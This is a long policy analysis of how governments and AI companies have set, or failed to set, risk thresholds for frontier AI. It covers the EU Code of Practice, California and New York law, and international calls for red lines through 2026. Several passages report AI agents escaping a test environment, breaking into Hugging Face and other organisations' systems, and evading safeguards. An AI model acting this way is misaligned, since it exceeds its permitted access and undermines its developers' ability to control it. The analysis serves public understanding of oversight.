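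Ivanov tried to measure this leak in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, using models whose weights anyone can download. He compared models with the same perplexity over time, scoring them on an index that combines many capability tests. Their scores rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models overall (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If the best open models gained 10 points in a year, models at a fixed perplexity would gain about 5.

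On that estimate, a fixed limit could at most halve the speed of progress. The effect might be smaller, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more money and effort into everything else. Ivanov cautions that his result may not apply to the leading closed models, which matter most here.

Comparing companies is also difficult because their models divide text into tokens differently and learn from different data, both of which affect the score. Testers could partly correct for this by measuring error per character instead of per token, but they would still need to agree on test passages that no company had trained on. OpenAI acknowledges that it based its own figures on a small amount of such unseen text.

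Anthropic replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, published its own loss figures and said he was eager to collaborate on shared measures. He considers loss an excellent research tool, but thinks a limit based on it would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game, and push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

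The last objection may be the most serious, because the limit could change how companies build AI as well as how fast. A company at the limit would have a strong reason to shift work into the stage that doesn't count toward it.

Kaplan's reply was still a step forward. Four days earlier, Mowshowitz had complained that Anthropic preferred capability tests but had named no concrete alternative. He had also urged the company to publish its figures. Two competitors have now disclosed commercially sensitive data to help develop a common limit, which is more than the Seoul governments are known to have exchanged on the subject.

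But OpenAI has not proposed a number. Constantin reports that its post does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it, or what would happen if one did not. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, so the proposal does include a safety condition. Perplexity does not measure weapons risk. A model with a very good score might refuse every dangerous request, while one with a worse score but specialised biology training might be more dangerous.

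### Delegation or default

Governments arguably delegated the setting of thresholds to companies. Britain and South Korea, as hosts, obtained the company commitments at Seoul, including one to set thresholds. Britain then ran a conference to help companies write their frameworks and, when asked the following year, said it expected them to keep their promises. Laws in the EU, California and New York now require companies to have frameworks but largely let them define the thresholds.

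The ministers probably did not mean to delegate the job to the companies in May 2024, because they announced the day after the companies' pledge that they would identify thresholds themselves. Governments and companies were supposed to consult each other, and only the companies' thresholds concerned the risk that remains after safeguards.

Anthropic's account supports the second reading, that companies filled a gap. The company had hoped that governments would act when models reached its thresholds, and that it could coordinate with them on later safeguards that would be hard for one company to provide alone. It would have had no reason to hope for this if governments had knowingly given companies the whole task.

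"Default" therefore seems the better description of 2024 and 2025, but it fits 2026 less well, at least in the United States. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the White House accord as making self-regulation the US government's formal response to a series of AI safety failures. The president openly acknowledged what he was leaving to the companies. His adviser David Sacks treated the matter as settled, while Amodei, who had just signed the accord, called it only "a start".

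Karpf objects to leaving so much to the industry, even when its leaders sound worried. He argues that Amodei's company is winning the race Amodei wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei's concern may be sincere, but a limit set by the leading company could also protect its lead. The experts in the OECD survey were also wary of leaving so much to the industry.

The companies partly concede the point in their recent proposals. Pachocki wants mandatory standards, Amodei wants a law, and OpenAI says society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence.

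## Thresholds in EU law and US state law, 2024 to 2026

The EU, California and New York had already passed binding laws on frontier AI by the time company leaders called for legislation in the autumn of 2026. Anyone who writes such a law has to decide:

- which models it covers
- which harms count as severe
- how dangerous a model may be before its developer has to hold it back

Legislators in the EU, California and New York chose which models to cover, mainly by setting a compute threshold. California and New York also used figures to define severe harm, which the Seoul ministers never did. All three let each company first decide how dangerous its own model may be, and only the EU has a regulator with the power to overrule that decision.

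### Which models the AI Act covers

Under the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, the heaviest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". This group includes any model with "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. That is hard to measure, so legislators added a compute threshold. Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it.

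Developers can estimate this figure with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion, and the company trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is nearly four times the EU's threshold but well below the 10^26 that California, New York and South Korea have since chosen.

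Crossing the threshold mostly shifts the burden of proof to the developer. A developer can argue that its model does not pose a systemic risk, but must show this from the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

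The 10^25 FLOP threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), but it is becoming a poor way to identify them. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's safety rules for these models assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the rules. In a July 2025 statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to update it, consider other thresholds based on capabilities, and give developers a quick way to contest the presumption. The Commission can change the figure, but 10^25 was still in the text in late July 2026, after the Digital Omnibus amendments.

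A company that crosses this threshold, wherever it is set, has to start assessing risks and may well conclude that its model is safe. The threshold therefore does not mark the point where risk becomes severe.

### The Code of Practice, step by step

The AI Act requires these companies to assess and reduce systemic risks but gives little detail on how. The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) provides that detail. Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, spent nine months drafting the Code with feedback from companies and civil society. Signing is voluntary because companies may show compliance with the Act in other ways, and following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance.

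A signatory starts by identifying the risks from its model. It must always consider four:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- people losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

This covers both dangers that ministers described at Seoul and adds two more. The company must also look for other systemic risks, for instance to public health or fundamental rights. The weapons risks in the Code include a model "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for malicious actors, where "significantly" is about as imprecise as "meaningfully" was at Seoul.

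The company then works out how each harm could come about, tests the model, and estimates the harm's probability and severity. The estimate doesn't have to be a number. The drafters' examples range from a label, such as "moderate" or "critical", to a grid of probabilities and damage in euros, with "X-Y" in place of figures.

The Code calls its thresholds systemic risk tiers. For each of the four compulsory risks, the company must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do. At least one tier must lie beyond the model's present abilities. The company describes the safeguards it would need at each tier and estimates when one of its models will exceed the highest tier reached so far. It must also explain why its tiers keep the risk acceptable, and it must leave a safety margin for problems such as tests that fail to reveal everything a model can do.

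A company might set one biological risk tier for models that help a novice grow a known pathogen, and a higher tier for models that help an expert design a new one. The company can still sell a model that reaches the lower tier if it judges that its safeguards make the risk acceptable. If a later model reaches the higher tier, the company has to define another tier above it.

A signatory may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable, individually and overall. Otherwise, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment. Where necessary, it must also restrict the model, keep it off the market, withdraw it or recall it. The companies made a similar promise at Seoul, but a regulator now has the right to see their reasoning.

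#### What the AI Office sees

That regulator is the AI Office, part of the European Commission. A signatory gives it an unredacted copy of its framework within five business days of approving it, and a report on each model by the time the model goes on the market. (A company acting in good faith may send the full report up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim version.) The report has to contain:

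- a detailed justification for why the risks are acceptable, and the conditions under which it would no longer hold
- the relevant test results, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test
- any available reports from independent evaluators

The AI Office can ask for more samples and a detailed description of the model's architecture. Signatories also have to report serious incidents. They have two days if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to someone's health.

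The public sees much less than the AI Office, because companies publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and can remove sensitive commercial information. Outsiders therefore often won't be able to check whether a model has crossed a tier, though the AI Office should be able to.

#### Where the Code is exact

The drafters did not describe how much help with a weapon is too much in the way they described the security that models need. Signatories have to protect their models from theft by outside attackers, and the glossary says they should be able to resist a team roughly as capable as ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to €1 million.

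The Code also partly addresses the problem of small increases that add up, which the Berkeley researchers had raised. A company has lighter duties for a model that scores no higher than a "safe reference model", and it may disregard minor improvements that do not materially increase the risk. But a model can serve as a reference only if it has had a full assessment of its own or was already on the market when the Code came out. A company therefore can't keep building on small increases without ever repeating the full process.

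### Can a company move its own line?

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies choose the level of risk they find acceptable but must do so in advance. This should stop them from accepting more risk just because a model is ready for release.

That constrains companies only to a limited extent. Under the Code, a company must have approved its framework at least two weeks before it puts a model on the market, but it may update the framework later. A company whose new model was approaching a tier could try to change the tier, though it would be hard to do so without the regulator noticing. The company would have to record the change and the reason for it, send the AI Office the new version, and keep its framework at least as good as the state of the art.

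The AI Office can also disagree with a company's conclusion. Under the Act, the Commission can evaluate a model itself and require safeguards if it finds a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. It can even make the company restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The EU can therefore decide that a particular model is too dangerous, which neither American state can do. But it has no published standard for that decision, so a company cannot know beforehand which models the Commission would consider too dangerous.

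### Signatories and enforcement

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No Chinese developer had signed as of that August.

Mistral's signing of the Code may be the most telling, because it was one of the Seoul signatories without a safety framework and now has to write one and give it to the AI Office. Meta refused to sign the Code but is still bound by the Act, so it has to show by other means that it complies.

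These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to the market, and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Digital Omnibus postponed other parts of the Act, but enforcement for general-purpose models began on schedule. Rules for "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those in sensitive uses, will now start in December 2027, or in August 2028 for AI inside products that are already regulated.

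On 24 August, within weeks of gaining its new powers, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with additional questions for companies whose models pose systemic risk. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such companies, wrote in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision had been very cooperative until then. He read the requests as a sign that the Office now expected companies to have their paperwork ready.

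Its first serious test involves AI agents that escaped their developers' control. In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. The Code's five-day deadline for reporting cyberattacks is meant to prevent this.

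On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes this threat as new in connection with specific incidents. By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

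It is unclear whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing, probably because the Act regulates companies that put models on the EU market, and a model still in the laboratory is not on the market yet. The Code applies during development as well as after release, so its signatories would find it awkward to argue that laboratory incidents are outside the AI Office's remit. But if the Act's duties don't apply during development, the Commission may not be able to enforce the part of the Code that does. This gap would matter a great deal for loss of control, because the most capable models often spend months inside a company before anyone else can use them.

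Staffing is another weakness. The regulator relies on companies to propose their own tiers, so it needs enough specialists to judge their justifications. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began. The chairs of the drafting groups had wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit and much higher pay for technical experts.

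### Severe harm in California and New York

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of the duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which is roughly five to eight companies according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*.

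California legislators defined a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to one of these outcomes:

- the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property

The harm must also result from the model doing one of three things: (1) giving expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; (2) carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or (3) evading the control of its developer or user.

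The law's threshold for weapons is a considerable advance on the Seoul statement. It covers "expert-level" help with creating or releasing a weapon. It excludes information that people could find in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model, which gives testers a baseline. It still doesn't specify whether the person getting help is a novice or a specialist.

A risk threshold combines severity and probability, but the 50-person and $1 billion figures measure only severity. The phrase "foreseeable and material" sets no figure for probability and could mean a chance of 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. It is also unclear what counts as a single incident. If an AI agent stole $1,000 from each of two million people over a year, the total would be $2 billion, but a court might treat each theft as a separate incident that falls below the $1 billion threshold.

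SB 53 lets large developers define which capabilities are dangerous. Each must publish a framework describing, among other things, how it defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. It must follow that framework, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law does not bar a developer from releasing a model that has crossed one of these thresholds unless the developer's own framework does.

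Companies can be penalized for breaking the commitments they wrote themselves, so a specific promise carries more legal risk than a vague one. That could encourage companies to loosen their frameworks. They must publish any significant change within 30 days and give their reasons, which offers some protection because customers and journalists can see what they removed.

#### New York's abandoned limit

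New York nearly went further. In June 2025 its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have banned large developers from deploying a model if doing so created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Courts routinely apply that sort of standard in negligence cases, even though "unreasonable" is not a number. Under this rule, someone other than the developer could have decided that a model was too dangerous to release.

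Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. She complained of broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, replaced the bill's text with a version modelled on California's law and removed the ban on deployment before it took effect.

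The new text of New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. It defines catastrophic risk the same way as California's SB 53 and also leaves companies to define their own thresholds. New York is stricter in other ways. Companies must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, where California usually allows 15 days. They must also file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and pay for the office's work. The office can write rules to implement the law and may consider additional reporting requirements, but it probably can't set a capability threshold, since the law leaves that to the companies.

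| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Presumption above 10^25 FLOP; Commission can designate others | Above 10^26 operations; most duties only for companies with revenue above $500 million | Same as California |
| Severe harm | Four compulsory risks and any others the company identifies; no figures | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident | Same as California |
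| Who decides when a model is too dangerous | The company, but the Commission can intervene | The company | The company |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Applies from | August 2025; enforceable from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

A company with worldwide sales of $20 billion could owe the EU a fine of $600 million, 600 times California's maximum for a single violation.

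#### Attempts to override the states

The federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, but on 11 December President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

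An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. The agencies would have to win in court, or Congress would have to pass a law that takes precedence. The order evidently didn't deter Hochul, who signed the RAISE Act eight days after it and three months later signed amendments that brought New York into line with California. The White House accord of September 2026 was not a law either, so it could not displace the states' rules.

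Federal law could still override the state thresholds. SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts it. If Congress overrode the state laws without defining severe harm itself, the figures of 50 people and $1 billion would lose their legal force.

### South Korea's compute threshold

South Korea, which co-hosted the Seoul summit, brought its AI Basic Act into force in January 2026. The act's safety duties for the most powerful systems start at a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which the government set by decree. Developers of these systems have to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life. As in the EU, the threshold only determines who has to assess risks. South Korea's threshold is ten times that of the EU, which also signed the Seoul pledge.

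### Does the EU's code fulfil the Seoul pledge?

There is a reasonable case that the Code fulfils the Seoul pledge, a few months late. It has a binding law behind it, with large fines, and most of the leading Western developers have signed it. The four risks it requires companies to address include both of the dangers in the Seoul statement. Companies must define measurable tiers for each risk, which resembles the ministers' plan to identify thresholds. Industry, academics and civil society helped draft the Code, much as the ministers had intended. Its chairs called it the best framework of its kind in the world and a possible starting point for global standards.

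There is also a case for leaving the tiers to companies. The 10^25 threshold shows how quickly a number in a law can become outdated, and Anthropic found even its own capability levels ambiguous once it had to apply them. A company can revise a tier in weeks, while amending EU law may take years.

But that argument supports a different policy from the one the ministers announced. They said they would identify the thresholds, working with the private sector. Under the Code, each company identifies its own thresholds and a regulator reviews them. Two companies could test equally capable models and reach opposite conclusions about whether their model crosses their own threshold, and both would have followed the Code. The Commission might object to one of them, but it has no common threshold against which it must judge either.

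The Code also isn't shared in the way the pledge implied, because only five of the 27 countries that signed at Seoul are in the EU. The other 22 had no vote on the Code, and the United States, where most of the companies are based, has no federal equivalent. European rules can influence what companies do elsewhere, because running one safety process is often easier than running several. That would spread the companies' own thresholds to other countries without any government agreeing to them.

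The AI Act already provided for codes of practice when ministers met in Seoul, so the EU would have needed to produce something like the Code even without the pledge.

On balance, the claim fails. The EU legally requires companies to have thresholds, which goes well beyond anything agreed in Seoul or Paris, but it has not specified where a severe-risk threshold lies. California came closer than the EU to defining severe harm, and New York briefly came closer to a legal limit on release.

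The AI Office may now be best placed to take the next step. It receives unredacted frameworks from competing companies, so it can see where their tiers agree. The chairs urged it to use this knowledge in international discussions while respecting trade secrets. It could also publish a common tier for one risk, such as helping novices with biological weapons, and require any company with a laxer tier to explain why.

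## New calls for red lines and capability thresholds, September 2025 to December 2026

While the EU and the American states left most of the choice of thresholds to companies, campaigners asked governments to make that choice together. On 22 September 2025 the journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate, told a United Nations meeting in New York about the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, an open statement urging governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. Almost exactly a year later, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission published a statement that raised the idea of an international institution to convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed", but like the *Global Call* it did not specify any thresholds.

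### Who signed the Global Call and what they wanted

The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), The Future Society, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines. Its first signatories were more than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations, according to the launch release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). More than 300 people and 90 organisations have now signed, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, and Ahmet Üzümcü, former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

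Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of information security, also signed, as did several senior Chinese academics. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) signed too, although it is one of the Seoul signatories without a safety framework or thresholds of its own.

No national government signed the call, which was addressed to governments. The signatories wanted much more than the Seoul ministers had planned, including an agreement that would be "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". They also wanted red lines to build on companies' voluntary commitments and make every developer of advanced AI "accountable to shared thresholds". On their website, the organisers suggest that governments could translate the companies' Seoul promises into shared risk thresholds, then write those into national regulation and public procurement rules.

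The organisers cite the companies' Seoul promises as a precedent, but not the pledge to identify thresholds that ministers from 27 countries made the next day. That is odd, because the ministers' pledge would have been the better precedent for a request to governments.

Their plan also conflates red lines, which allow no exceptions, with company thresholds, most of which are conditional. One of the organisers' examples of a red line already in use is OpenAI's rule for models with a critical level of hacking ability, which is to halt development until the company has specified good enough safeguards. If governments copied that rule, they would have a capability threshold. To turn it into a red line, they would have to remove the exception for safeguards, and companies that accepted the threshold might well oppose that change.

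### Why the organisers named no line

The organisers offer about ten examples of possible red lines but do not endorse any of them. Some concern what people do with AI, such as delegating nuclear launch authority to it or deploying a chatbot that pretends to be human. The others concern what AI systems themselves can do. Governments might prohibit:

- deploying systems that "facilitate the development of weapons of mass destruction"
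- releasing, without control, hacking agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure
- building systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation
- building systems that people cannot shut down immediately after losing control of them

The weapons example is no more exact than "meaningfully assist" was at Seoul. The hacking example is more exact because the organisers add three minimum conditions, one of which is that a model finds and exploits unknown software flaws faster than defenders can patch them. Testers could at least try to measure this by comparing how long a model takes to produce a working attack with how long software makers usually take to issue a fix. They would still have to decide which software to include and how often the model must be faster.

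A call for red lines that doesn't specify any can be criticized as empty. People could sign it with different lines in mind, some mainly wanting to stop AI-assisted biological attacks and others social scoring. A government could welcome it without giving anything up.

The organisers reply that the definitions "will have to be the result of scientific-diplomatic dialogues". This reply has some merit, since lines chosen by a few campaign groups would carry little authority, and the experts in the OECD survey had preferred a broad panel. Naming a line early would also have lost the campaign some signatures, though the organisers do not give that as a reason.

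But negotiators need a draft to argue over. The Seoul ministers also left the details to later collaboration, and no known draft followed. The organisers could have offered the Berkeley researchers' 25-point threshold for weapons as a starting proposal. In their reply, the organisers explained why the final line should come from negotiation, but not why negotiations should start without a draft.

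#### Agreement on subjects

Since the launch, the organisers have held six workshops in five countries and talked to diplomats from more than twenty countries. Participants came from the EU, Britain, Brazil, India, Singapore, Japan, Canada, Denmark and UNESCO, as well as from AI companies. The organisers say participants in every workshop independently identified the same six areas: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive hacking; autonomous weapons; mass manipulation; and children's safety.

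This is only mild evidence that governments could agree on what to cover, because the same organisers ran all six workshops and had already published examples on most of these subjects. The first three areas and mass manipulation are also the four compulsory risks in the EU's Code of Practice, so participants seem to have confirmed a list that regulators already had. The organisers do not report that anyone proposed a level for any item on it.

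The campaign's account of its momentum also warrants some caution. The organisers name US Vice President JD Vance among the leaders who have voiced support for binding international guardrails, but this is hard to reconcile with his February 2025 speech in Paris.

More promising work may be under way at the OPCW, the body that enforces the global ban on chemical weapons. The organisers report that in March 2026 it began developing a list of ways people might misuse AI in connection with these weapons. Its staff know which steps in making a nerve agent are hard, and defining "meaningfully assist" would require that knowledge. But a list of possible misuses falls well short of a threshold, and chemical weapons are only one of the dangers.

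### The end-of-2026 deadline

The organisers chose 2026 because they thought waiting longer would leave less room to act. They cited expert forecasts with a median date of 2027 for AI that could replicate and spread across the internet on its own. They also noted that the leading companies already rated their newest models as a medium or high risk for biological misuse.

They suggested that a new UN scientific panel first describe the technical consensus on verifiable red lines. Governments would then endorse some initial red lines at a summit in India in February 2026, and a UN meeting in Geneva that July would produce a fuller set. By the end of the year, the UN General Assembly could pass a resolution welcoming the red lines and inviting negotiations. Alternatively, a group of willing countries could issue a ministerial statement launching talks on a treaty.

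The call's signatories wanted a working, enforceable agreement by the end of 2026, but the last stage of the organisers' timetable was only to start negotiations by then. Fifteen months is a short time to agree a treaty, so the timetable was probably closer to what they expected.

As of 5 December 2026, with less than four weeks left, governments have announced no agreement on red lines. There is also no sign of the easier alternatives, a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a ministerial statement launching them. The closest thing to a result is a declaration that nine governments signed in November, but it contains no shared limits on risk.

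#### The India AI Impact Summit

The Indian summit, which followed the one in Paris, was the natural place for governments to resume work on the Seoul pledge. The Global Call's organisers hoped governments would endorse initial red lines there, and held one of their workshops in Delhi during the summit.

There is no sign that the governments did so. The organisers' later list of achievements includes the workshop but no red line or threshold from the summit, and they would hardly have left out something they had asked for. When the governments that met in Paris in November listed the efforts that had laid the groundwork for their declaration, they credited Seoul, for the companies' commitments, and the June G7 meeting at Evian, but not Delhi. They would have had good reason to cite a threshold for severe risk if the Delhi summit had produced one.

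### How the Call for Control came about

At the G7 summit in France in June 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for an "international forum" where countries could draw up guardrails, and said the task should not be left to technology companies, Newsday reported. The week before, the Trump administration had barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest and most powerful models. President Macron said it was a "good thing" that American officials recognised the danger, but called their reaction "strictly nationalist".

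The American order shows that, even without an international definition of "dangerous", a government can treat particular models as too dangerous to share. It also shows why other countries might want such a definition, since those affected by the order had no say in what counted as too dangerous.

By September several heads of AI companies were warning about the pace of development. The Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, began phoning other leaders. He told the news agency NTB that if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of what they produced, governments would have stepped in, according to Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026).

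Støre and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, launched their statement on 21 September, during the week world leaders gathered at the UN. Some reports give the date as 22 September, when the Dutch government published it. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) contains the full text.

### The three requests

The leaders begin with recent cases of AI systems getting round safeguards during tests, exploiting vulnerabilities and gaining unauthorised access to real systems. They then call for three things:

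1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should develop and coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can obtain scientific expertise and trusted evaluations.
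3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed.

The first request is slightly odd, because companies can test their own models but only governments can make testing mandatory. It may also miss incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, because a rule that applies only before release could come too late for a model that is dangerous during development.

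The third request goes further than anything governments wrote at Seoul or in Paris in 2025, since it attaches a consequence to crossing a threshold. Officials from a few dozen countries would have to meet. This is a mild consequence, so a developer with billions of dollars at stake would have less reason to contest every figure than if crossing the threshold meant a ban. A false alarm would only take up some of the officials' time, so governments could start with a fairly crude threshold and improve it.

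But the leaders did not say which capabilities they meant or who would choose the thresholds. An institution that can "set standards" might set thresholds too, or it might rely on those in company frameworks, which would mean different thresholds for different models. Press coverage made the idea sound more settled. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, describes a body that would convene states when AI passes "agreed-upon thresholds". The leaders wrote only "capability thresholds", and nobody has agreed on any. Descriptions of the Seoul pledge similarly overstated it within a day of its signing.

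There is also a gap between the second and third requests, because the leaders did not ask anyone to report worrying test results to the new institution. Suppose an outside evaluator, using the access called for in the first request, finds that an unreleased model can guide a novice through making a pathogen. The second request would have governments share reports of serious safety incidents, but no incident has happened yet. The new institution could not call a meeting about the finding until someone reported it.

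The statement sets no deadline for any of this.

### Nine of the Seoul countries

The Finnish presidency's list has 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission, including both the president and the prime minister of Finland. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) also gives the number of countries as 20, but Stanciuc counts 21.

Nine of the 20 countries had signed the Seoul pledge: Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The EU had signed at Seoul as well, and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, signed this time. The other eleven countries were new:

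- four Nordic countries (Denmark, Finland, Iceland and Norway)
- two Baltic ones (Estonia and Latvia)
- Bahrain, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Moldova and South Africa

Of the 27 countries that planned in 2024 to identify thresholds, 18 were missing from the launch list of a 2026 statement that mentioned thresholds. The 18 included the Seoul hosts, Britain and South Korea, as well as the United States, Japan and India. China, which had not joined the 2024 plan, was also missing from the list.

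France was not on the list either, although it had hosted the summit where the Seoul proposals were due. Two days after the launch, Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reported that the French minister for AI had not commented, and cautioned that a missing signature did not mean opposition. That seems right, since the statement stayed open for other leaders to join and France cited it approvingly seven weeks later.

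A coalition without the largest powers can still achieve something. The Global Call's organisers give the example of the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which middle powers and campaigners negotiated even though the biggest military powers refused to join. The comparison is limited, because a country that joins the mine ban can give up its own mines, while most of the countries on the Finnish list have no frontier models to give up. They do have customers for those models. Germany, Spain, Canada and Australia could together make access to their markets depend on testing, as the EU already can, but they did not threaten to do so.

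### The Security Council, Washington and Beijing

The UN Security Council held a meeting on AI on 23 September, two days after the launch. Governments later listed the meeting among the efforts that had helped prepare for cooperation, but there is no sign that the Council adopted a threshold or took up the proposed institution. The Council can bind every UN member, but each of its five permanent members can veto its resolutions, and none of them had signed the Call for Control.

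The United States and China have one agreement that fits the strict definition of a red line. In 2024 their presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to the Global Call's organisers, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed the need for guardrails on AI at a summit in 2026. The organisers mention no threshold from the summit.

The nuclear agreement was possible partly because it concerns a use of AI that each government controls directly. Neither side had to measure what a model can do or inspect a private company, whereas a threshold for help with biological weapons would require both. The agreement is therefore good evidence that the two rivals can rule out a use of AI, but rather weak evidence that they could agree on how much a model may help a novice make such weapons.

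### Britain's plans for the G20

In the same week as the Call for Control, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI when Britain chairs the G20, a group of large economies. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) reported in November that the British government still intended to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027.

The G20 has one clear advantage over the Finnish and Norwegian list, which is that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India all belong to it. But G20 governments act by consensus, so the most reluctant member would largely decide how exact a threshold could be. Leaders also usually meet towards the end of the year, and an agreement reached then would come most of a year after the Global Call's deadline and well over two years after the Seoul one.

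Britain has not published what it would propose. On 12 November, the AI ministers of Britain and Norway signed the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026). They agreed to explore closer work on testing between their AI institutes and planned more dialogue on making countries' rules for advanced AI compatible. They did not mention thresholds, and they specified that the statement created no legal obligations. Norway will have another forum in 2027, when it chairs digital cooperation among the Nordic and Baltic countries. It has made frontier AI safety its main focus for the role, according to *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (Nordic Defence Sector, 2026).

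### The Paris Call of November 2026

France returned to the subject on 9 November, when Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, company executives and researchers, many of them by video. The meeting produced the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).

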